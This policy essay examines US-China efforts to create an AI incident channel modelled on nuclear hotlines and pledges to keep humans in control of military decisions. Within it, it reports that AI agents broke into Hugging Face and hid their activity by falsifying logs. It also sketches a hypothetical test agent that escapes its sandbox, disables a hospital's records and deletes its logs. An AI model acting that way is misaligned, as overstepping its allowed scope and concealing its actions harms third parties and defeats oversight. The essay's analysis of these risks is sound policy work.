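The Biden administration did this too. At the White House briefing before Lima, an official said that AI discussions with China had "paved the way" for each country to support the other's resolution at the United Nations. But the General Assembly passed the American resolution in March 2024, two months before the only formal round of AI talks, in Geneva, so any discussions that helped win China's support for it must have been earlier contacts.

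When officials speak to reporters after a meeting, they have less to lose in the bargaining and more to gain from looking successful. An earlier low forecast makes the result look better, and without a written text, critics cannot easily check what the other side accepted. Boasting can still do some good. After Bessent's remarks, the administration would be embarrassed if it let an AI system start a major military operation by itself, and more embarrassed if he had said exactly what counts as a major operation.

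### What modesty may cost

Low expectations can be self-fulfilling. If officials expect a meeting to produce nothing, they have little reason to write proposals or persuade reluctant agencies to accept them. They then arrive with no proposals for the presidents to approve.

Kennedy warned before the Washington summit that the two governments' failure to set an agenda could mean "few if any guardrails on AI". He added that this outcome "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". Low expectations let leaders neglect a problem without being blamed. Before November, experts told VOA that the next round could succeed without a sweeping agreement, and that exchanging information about recent incidents would be enough to show that both sides were serious. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the two sides exchanged such information.

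More ambitious promises can sometimes help leaders at home. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted to do what other governments were asking, and the deal helped that minority win.

Detailed rules for reporting AI incidents have American supporters. The day before Trump and Xi's talks in Washington, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a global alert system, according to Roytburg. If Trump had publicly sought such rules, he could have used this support against officials who objected, but he would also have given Wicker and others more to attack.

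The strongest reason to think officials lost very little by making modest promises is McGuire's view that the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. If he is right, bigger promises would mostly have led to more disappointment. Kyle Chan of Brookings also said in The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The presidents' statements in November went further than those in September, but there is no text for either the military pledge or the guardrails, so the statements are weak evidence against McGuire. He is probably right that the two governments will not soon agree to limit their most advanced models. His argument is a less convincing excuse for leaving the September agreement unfinished. Both presidents have already accepted an incident channel, so Bessent and He Lifeng could have promised in October to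 name the people who would answer it, and set a date, without asking either president for anything new.

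## Incident channels and hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline between nuclear rivals in 1963, after a crisis in which their messages had travelled dangerously slowly.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first settlement offer, a 3,000-word message. Before they had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) attributes the avoidance of war to some combination of skill and luck.

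The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. It connected teletype machines, which print messages typed at the other end, by a cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The link was never a phone line, although films tend to show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language. Typing was slower than talking, but it gave the reader time to think and translators an exact text to work from.

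The first American test message on the hotline was the sentence about a quick brown fox that uses every letter of the alphabet. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sunset over Moscow. Operators kept testing the line every hour to catch failures quickly. According to a statement quoted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

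Such a crisis came in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours in the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages over the hotline, by American officials' count. Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew, in what the Israeli and American governments later called a mistake. American forces rushed towards the ship, and Moscow might have thought they were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin where they were going and why. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could check what he said.

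The line was also much faster than the cables of 1962. On the last day of the Six-Day War, Kosygin wrote at 10.05, Johnson replied at 10.58 (LBJ Presidential Library, *Hotline message, LBJ to Kosygin, 6/10/67, 10.58 AM*), and Kosygin wrote again at 11.43, so each side answered within an hour.

Historians have since questioned how much the hotline helped. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, note that Moscow started most of the exchanges. In the published version, *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), they conclude that Moscow used the line much more broadly than the two sides had intended because it did not regard the line as special. They also consider a hotline poorly suited to negotiation, and less useful if ordinary diplomacy cannot match its speed. Two leaders might agree on a ceasefire within minutes while the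 diplomats who have to arrange it are still waiting for instructions.

### Duties to report, and offices to do it

The 1963 memorandum did not require either side to report anything. The United States and the Soviet Union added that duty on 30 September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each would also notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

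The duty to report interference is especially relevant to AI because it applies to the side that notices a problem, even if the other side caused it. The agreement also lets either government ask the other for information about an unexplained incident. Contact can therefore begin even if the country where the accident started is not the first to discover it.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted centres that could help manage a crisis, but the governments gave the centres the narrower job of passing on the notices that arms control agreements require. Staff are on duty day and night. If a treaty requires notice that a missile has moved to another base, for example, an officer sends a standard form without involving a minister.

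Routine notices keep the equipment working and the staff in practice. They also make a message from the other side less alarming, since most messages are mundane. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks an AI channel with similar short forms would make both governments work out technical and organizational questions they have so far avoided.

But she sees an important difference. The nuclear centres tell the other side what their governments are doing with their own weapons. Before a government could warn about a frontier model, it would usually have to hear about the incident from a company.

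### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. American officials who called it after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 got no answer, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their paper draws on research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

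The hotline also contributed nothing in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The two governments had to settle whose fault the collision was and when the crew could leave.

In 2008 the two defence ministries set up a telephone link of their own. Calls require 48 hours' notice, so it is more useful for planned conversations than for emergencies. The link did not get the two sides talking in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, soon after the shooting, but China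 declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The equipment does not seem to have been the problem in any of these cases. In a crisis, Chinese officials may be unwilling to say anything until their leaders have agreed on a position. Karson and Koh also describe silence as a way for Beijing to show displeasure.

Chinese officials also have a more principled objection to crisis lines. Most dangerous encounters between the two armed forces happen near China, where American planes and ships come to watch the coast or assert their right to pass. Beijing thinks the best way to prevent a collision is for them to stay away. On this view, a line expected to contain accidents might make Washington more willing to send planes and ships, much as wearing a seat belt might make a driver more willing to speed.

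The United States replies that the flights are legal and will continue with or without a hotline, so refusing to answer only makes an accident harder to contain. The record gives this some support, since the EP-3 was flying near Hainan seven years before the defence link existed. But that shows only that the flights took place without a link. A line that Beijing always answered could still lead to more flights, or bolder ones.

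The seat-belt argument, that protection encourages risk-taking, is weaker for AI. A laboratory decides how carefully to test an agent mainly by weighing cost, competition and its own rules, and its engineers are unlikely to take more risks because two governments have a hotline. A bigger worry is that a government could break into its rival's networks on purpose and then use the channel to claim the break-in was an accident.

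Beijing may also be more interested in this channel than it was in earlier ones. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They think Beijing is least likely to demand concessions for taking part if both governments feel about equally at risk. That is sensible, but both governments also wanted to avoid a war in 2001, so a shared sense of risk may not be enough.

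### Inside the country where the incident starts

The two governments have not said who will staff the AI channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A useful warning takes seven steps. A company has to notice something has gone wrong and tell its government. Officials then have to decide the incident is serious enough to report, one office has to take charge, and its message has to contain information the other side can use. The other side has to confirm that it received the message, and the two have to stay in touch until the incident is over. If each step works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all seven work less than half the time (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

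Companies are not always good at the first step, finding out what happened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide what they were doing, so a developer cannot count on its own test records to learn what an agent has done.

The Australian breach happened in June, during an internal exercise at OpenAI. The company said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Al-Sayed notes that some of this year's incidents became public only because companies reported them, and that some came to light only months later. There may well be others that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

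The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September may improve detection. On 3 December the administration met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA (2026), a Singaporean news outlet. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then the companies should also announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 they aim to have minimum standards for those controls and to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

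Those controls address the kind of failure that the incident channel is for, but none of the published milestones requires a company to tell the government when a control fails. An auditor might discover an incident months after a Chinese hospital needed to know about it.

Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States does not appear to have a general federal requirement of this kind. The June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, according to Asia Society, but participation is voluntary. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If an AI agent attacked a large hospital, the law would cover reports from the hospital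 but not from the agent's developer.

California goes further, with a state law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Even 24 hours is too slow to prevent a misunderstanding that develops overnight. The law also defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an attack in which an AI agent locked a hospital's records without hurting anyone might not count.

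China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have four. But the rules mainly cover harm to networks in China. A hospital in Wuhan would have to report an American AI agent in its system, but a Chinese laboratory might not have to report that its own agent had entered an Ohio hospital's system. So in both countries the victim has a clearer duty to report than the developer, although the developer usually knows more about what the agent was supposed to do.

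Al-Sayed thinks a channel copied from the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing quickly and negotiations will take time. Their argument is stronger, provided each side can also use the channel to ask questions. If Beijing asked about an AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computer systems, American officials could call the few laboratories able to build such an agent, even if no law had required them to report it. This would be slower than a prompt warning, and an uncooperative company could refuse to answer, but it would be better than leaving Beijing to guess.

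### Between the two governments

The next step is to agree on which incidents to report, because the American proposal's criterion, a threat to national security, is vague.

Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorized access by an AI agent, would cover many incidents, some trivial. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh would limit emergency notices to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

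If an AI agent entered a hospital network and left without copying or breaking anything, only Triolo's test would clearly cover the incident. A test based on harm would miss it, yet Chinese engineers who found the agent's traces a month later could easily conclude that an American intelligence service had been preparing an attack. The governments could instead ask whether the other side might reasonably mistake an incident for an attack, and send less urgent notices about smaller incidents in a weekly summary.

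Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can warn of an accident fairly easily. It could also warn of an attack by criminals, but it would be very unlikely to announce its own. Partly for this reason, Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. But the government receiving a warning may not know whether it is facing an accident or an attack.

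Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department could lead on the American side, since it already runs the US nuclear centre. It would get technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main government contact for frontier developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator.

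Each of these offices has only part of what the job needs. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between officials who understand frontier models and those with the authority to act. CAISI can test models but cannot order a company to do anything. Its position in Washington is also unsettled. The White House pushed out its new head in April, four days after he started. Bessent has influence with the president but only a small staff to work on AI, which the Treasury does not usually handle. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

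Experts disagree about whether the military should run the hotline. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because Beijing is more likely to cut off military contacts during a political dispute. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would divide the work and adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, which could include drones or ships.

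A civilian office is the obvious contact for an incident at a hospital. But an AI agent could also end up in a network connected to nuclear command, and Al-Sayed notes that American policy suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. Civilian staff would therefore need a quick, rehearsed way to reach both the armed forces and the president.

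The governments have not published a format for the messages. Karson and Koh want them to contain technical facts, not intelligence or arguments about who is to blame, and suggest borrowing from existing forms such as the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. Chan thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A first message could give the time of the incident, the internet addresses the agent used, and instructions for recognizing and removing it, none of which requires a company to reveal how its model works.

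Jiang's hotline would let a government say whether an action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. "Under investigation" may be the most valuable option, because officials who have to choose between "accident" and "attack" in the first hour will either delay the message or risk being wrong.

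Given what happened in 2001 and 2023, the two governments would also be wise to agree on how quickly each side confirms that it has received a message. There is no public sign that they have done so. A duty officer could confirm receipt within ten minutes without committing the government to anything, as long as the two sides agreed beforehand that "received" does not mean "believed". Karson and Koh would also use the line regularly for non-emergency exchanges, so that both sides get used to answering.

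There is also no public information about the last step, following up. Godek and Elmgren propose that the two sides consult after each incident and review what happened. They would also include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity experts in the dialogue. Companies would be especially helpful in a review because their engineers have the records. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the governments would use the system effectively.

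Any design also has to satisfy officials who worry that the channel could expand beyond its original purpose. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A voluntary line that only carries messages should meet that condition.

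Some supporters of the talks have been cautious too. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in July that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to expect in the next phase. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent, which would be close to an incident channel. The September agreement went somewhat further by creating a separate channel, but it did not set red lines.

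### A hospital in Wuhan

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing how well an AI agent can find security flaws. The agent is meant to attack only a practice network, but a setup mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet. At midnight in Beijing, which is 8 a.m. in California, the agent finds a badly protected server at a hospital in Wuhan, treats it as part of the exercise and breaks in.

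By 1 a.m. the agent has reached the computers that hold patient records, and nurses cannot open the records. The hospital switches to paper and sends ambulances elsewhere. At 2 a.m. its technicians see that the intruder is communicating with rented servers in the United States and deleting the logs of its activity. They report the intrusion to the authorities at 3 a.m., within the four-hour limit.

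An hour later, Chinese security officials think a laboratory might have lost control of an agent, or an American intelligence service might be practising for a larger attack. The deleted logs seem to suggest an intelligence service, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face also falsified logs, and no intelligence service had told them to.

At 4 a.m. in Beijing, around noon in California, the laboratory notices unexpected traffic. Engineers shut down the agent half an hour later.

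Without a channel, the laboratory's lawyers might spend the rest of the day working out what had happened and whom they had to tell. Chinese leaders would hear in a 9 a.m. briefing that somebody in the United States had disabled a hospital, probably on purpose. They could order their own hackers into American networks, perhaps only to prepare for retaliation. American agencies might then detect those hackers and take the intrusion for an unprovoked attack. The existing defence link would not help much, since a call requires 48 hours' notice.

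Now suppose there is a channel, and the laboratory has a duty to use it. The laboratory calls the American duty office at 5 a.m. Beijing time. At 5.30 the office sends its Chinese counterpart a short message to report that an American company's test agent entered the network of at least one Chinese hospital at about midnight, and that the company stopped it at 4.30. The message lists the addresses the agent used, explains how to remove any software it left behind, and notes that the company does not yet know whether the agent entered other networks. The Chinese office confirms receipt at 5.40.

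The technicians in Wuhan can check much of this themselves. By 7 a.m. they know that the addresses match their records, that the activity stopped at 4.30 and that the removal instructions work. Officials at the 9 a.m. briefing can now say that an accident is the more likely explanation. At noon a second message reports that the agent also entered a clinic in Changsha, where staff had not noticed the intrusion.

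The warning is convincing because a government is much more likely to send one after an accident than after an attack. Suppose there were 200 such break-ins, half of them accidents and half attacks. Suppose also that Washington warned Beijing after 60 of the accidents, since companies missed or concealed the rest, and sent a false warning as cover after 5 of the attacks. Beijing would then receive 65 warnings, only 5 of them after attacks. A warning would therefore lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that a break-in was an attack from 50% to about 8%.

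These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the number of false warnings. If Washington sent false warnings after 40 of the 100 attacks, 40% of all warnings would be false, and a warning would reassure Beijing only slightly.

An intelligence service has less reason to send a false warning if the warning must include details. Giving Beijing its addresses and removal instructions would ruin its own operation, while simply claiming that it was all an accident would reveal almost nothing. The messages most useful to the hospital are therefore also the most believable, but the sender may be tempted to leave out the details that make them so in order to protect its secrets.

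A channel can also make the absence of a warning look more suspicious. In the first example, 135 of the 200 break-ins come without a warning, and 95 of those, about 70%, are attacks. If Washington instead warned Beijing after 90 of the 100 accidents, that share would rise to about 90%. Washington would then look guilty if a laboratory failed to notice that its agent had broken in. Beijing should ask Washington about the intruder before concluding that the break-in was an attack, and both governments should agree in advance that failing to warn is not an admission of guilt.

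Even a detailed and truthful message might not convince Beijing. The example message arrives two and a half hours after the hospital reported the intruder, so a suspicious official could say that Washington confessed only because it had been caught. The company may also work for the American government. The National Security Agency, which carries out cyber operations abroad, is helping to assess powerful models under the June executive order, and Chinese officials could suspect that it was involved in the "test". If a forgotten copy of the agent became active again at 6 a.m., the claim that the company had stopped it would look like a lie. The sender should therefore say what it does not know, as the American office did about other networks.

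American officials would be just as suspicious if a Chinese agent entered the hospital in Ohio. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Officials who believe Beijing knows what its companies are doing will find it hard to believe that one of those companies let an agent escape by accident, particularly if Beijing refuses to name the company.

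Reviews after small incidents could gradually reduce this suspicion. If investigators in Ohio had checked ten earlier Chinese warnings against their own records and found them accurate, they would have good reason to take the next one seriously. If the two governments use the channel only for catastrophes, they will have no such record by which to judge the first warning.

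## Pledges to keep humans in control of military decisions

The United States and China have tried to prevent one kind of disaster by promising that people will make certain military decisions. An incident channel, by contrast, is useful only after an AI system has done something wrong. The two countries made one such promise, about nuclear weapons, in Lima in 2024, and Bessent says they made a much broader one in Shenzhen in 2026.

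### The Lima statement

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account, which the Ministry of Commerce reprinted in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the same words.

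The promise does not mention AI, but both readouts place it among remarks about AI. In the Chinese-language report by Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, it is the last clause of a sentence on governing AI. Xinhua's shorter *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the connection explicit by adding that humans should have this control "instead of AI".

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not apply to other weapons, and either country could still let AI detect an attack, advise the president on how to respond or guide a missile after launch. The American readout adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", a vague statement that the Chinese readout omits.

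China had been reluctant to agree even to this. In September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a document in Seoul that called for human control of nuclear decisions, but China refused. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes "months of reported resistance" before the presidents agreed. When a reporter in Lima asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China's position had changed, he said that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporter to "fill in the gaps", according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

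A likely reason for the change is that the Lima statement covered less, mentioning only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul document called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which would include much of the work of detecting an attack and advising leaders. Xi may also have preferred a statement between two great powers to a text that other governments had drafted.

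The promise required little of either side. The United States had already made it official policy in 2022. Xi heads the commission that commands China's armed forces, and the Communist Party insists on absolute control over them, so he is unlikely to want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China also says it will never use nuclear weapons first. It has traditionally planned to survive an attack and retaliate later, which leaves time for people to decide.

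That last reason is getting weaker. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones land. China's leaders would then have only minutes to decide, and would be much more tempted to use a machine that could analyse the attack in seconds.

Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and called the promise a place to start. He worried that two nuclear powers might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area. He also admitted he had no assurance that Trump would keep the promise. Neither government seems to have withdrawn it since.

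### What the two presidents may have promised in Shenzhen

In one interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If taken literally, this is a rule both countries already break. Their warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow.

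He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a pledge that is easier to keep. Finally, as The Straits Times also reported, he said that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". This third version covers only the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and then let AI choose every target.

Since the first version cannot be meant literally, much depends on the word "major", which neither government has defined. Sinking an aircraft carrier would surely count, but a cyberattack that closes an air base for a day might not. The hardest case is a large number of small actions. If AI ordered a hundred drone strikes in an hour, together they could start a war even if each one was minor.

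"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in Lima, because someone who switches a system on in the morning is involved in everything it does that day, even without controlling it.

China has neither confirmed nor denied any of Bessent's versions publicly. Its readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention armed forces in connection with AI. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail. Trump spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a phrase too vague to show what he meant.

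The two governments had time to put their AI understanding in writing, since Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration on other subjects on the day of the meeting. The journalist Ozimek found that the three governments published nearly identical versions of it, which differed mainly in the order of the names. Russia was not part of the AI understanding, so the omission of AI from that declaration means little. But Trump and Xi also issued no text of their own on AI. Xinhua reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be an obvious place for such a text.

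### From sensor to launch

People or machines have to do several jobs between the first sign of an attack and a missile launch, and "human control" means something different in each.

| Step | What AI could do | What human control could require |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Spot a launch in satellite or radar data | Officers check the alarm against a separate sensor |
| Analysis | Judge what the object is and who sent it | Analysts see the original data and can disagree |
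| Recommendation | Rank the possible responses | Staff prepare an option of their own |
| Authorization | Approve the attack | A named person gives the order |
| Execution | Choose targets and steer weapons | A person can call off the attack |

Read strictly, the Lima statement covers only authorization. But the person who gives the order relies on the steps that come before it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If software had passed the alarm straight to Soviet leaders, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but without Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false.

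Authorization can also be less clear than it looks, because a person can give it in advance. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic, but decided to have officers in a bunker take the final step. If they had made it automatic, a human would still have decided to switch it on. A government could argue that such a machine satisfies the Lima statement, although most people would say the statement should prevent it.

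Specialists often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. The second arrangement works if the person has time to intervene. An operator can recall a drone that is ten minutes from its target, but can do little about an interceptor that hits in eight seconds.

### Approving every strike

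A rule that a person must approve each attack can still leave the decisions to a machine. Suppose that, in a war over Taiwan, an officer supervises an AI system that searches for mobile missile launchers. If the system recommends 240 strikes during her eight-hour shift, and none can go ahead without her approval, she has an average of two minutes to decide on each.

Checking a recommendation properly takes 15 minutes, because she has to look at the original images and ask another unit what it can see. She could check 32 recommendations, but only if she ignored the other 208. Her commander doesn't want any launchers to escape, so he expects her to answer all 240. She reads the system's summaries and approves all the recommendations.

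If the system is right 95% of the time, 12 of the 240 strikes hit something else, such as a crane truck. Those 12 would have happened without her. Yet the records show 240 human decisions, and her government can truthfully say that AI launched none of the attacks by itself.

Reading the summaries more carefully would not help much, because the system wrote them. If it mistook a crane for a missile tube, the summary will describe a missile tube. She also has more to fear from rejecting a strike than from approving one. If she rejects a strike on a real launcher that then fires on a ship, everybody will ask why, whereas if she approves a strike on a truck, she can say that the system had been right 19 times out of 20.

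Something similar happened with much simpler software in the 2003 Iraq war, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, but the operators had the power to hold fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

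In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military rejected this account and said its analysts examined targets independently.

An army can test whether its officers are really deciding by secretly adding 20 false recommendations to an exercise and counting how many an officer rejects. If she approves 19 of them, her review adds almost nothing. The remedy is to give her more time or more colleagues, but both have drawbacks. If she received only 32 recommendations a shift, she could check them all, but some of the launchers that nobody had time to look at would survive and fire. A pledge that doesn't mention time or information leaves each army to choose between careful review and speed, and in wartime most will choose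 speed.

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. So human control does not guarantee fewer errors. The better argument for it is that one officer's misreading usually affects one ship, while a flaw in widely used software could lead hundreds of units to make the same mistake within minutes.

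### An older promise about nuclear war

Governments have much more experience with another unverifiable declaration, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan said this to Congress in 1984, a year before the Geneva statement. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France adopted it on 3 January 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so again in Shenzhen. It appears in the last of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), after one on petroleum and another on the immunity of state officials.

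The INF Treaty came about two years after the 1985 Geneva statement. Seven weeks after the 2022 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. The wording was the same both times, but in 1985 negotiators were already working on arms cuts and both leaders wanted them to succeed.

The latest version looks more like the one from 2022 than the one from 1985. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin said nobody would have to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington,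 called the repeated sentence "positive" but said "much more than rhetoric" was necessary.

None of this contradicts the sentence, which expresses a belief about nuclear war. A government can sincerely hold that belief and still build more warheads to deter such a war. A human-control pledge is potentially more useful because it describes a procedure, which officials can write into orders.

The nuclear sentence does have one advantage over the Shenzhen pledge. Its wording is fixed, so everyone can tell whether a new leader repeats it or refuses to. Bessent gave more than one version of the Shenzhen pledge, so a future president would have to choose between them before reaffirming it.

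### What each country's own rules say

Any changes the pledges have caused should appear in laws, orders, budgets and votes, but most of what can be found there predates the pledges.

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before use. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency.

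The Pentagon chose the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. The directive is still much more detailed than the Shenzhen pledge, since it specifies who must review a weapon and when. But it is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had been working on the act for months before the presidents met in Lima, so the Lima statement probably did not prompt this policy.

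In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two broader bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and to keep soldiers' skills from fading. Congress has passed neither. The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, which may help if Kelly tries again in January, but Trump could veto a bill he thought held the military back.

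The administration has been expanding the use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September, less than a week after Trump and Xi's talks in Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to increase the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. This expansion is compatible with the Shenzhen pledge if people still launch the major operations, but it will increase the number of decisions somebody has to supervise, as happened with the officer who had 240 recommendations.

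In February 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with Anthropic, partly because the company would not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that worked without human involvement, but insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. A government may plan to keep people involved in military decisions and still refuse outside limits that would require it to do so.

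China's official position forbids very little, although it sounds strict. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on weapons, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable: they are lethal, work without any human control from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves new behaviour beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and one with an off switch would fall outside the definition. A second Chinese paper, in 2021, urged governments to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

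Chinese military writers have been more enthusiastic. They expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which the side that decides faster wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. The PLA may also want AI to advise officers whose judgment it doubts. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. Officers with these weaknesses would be badly placed to overrule the AI's advice.

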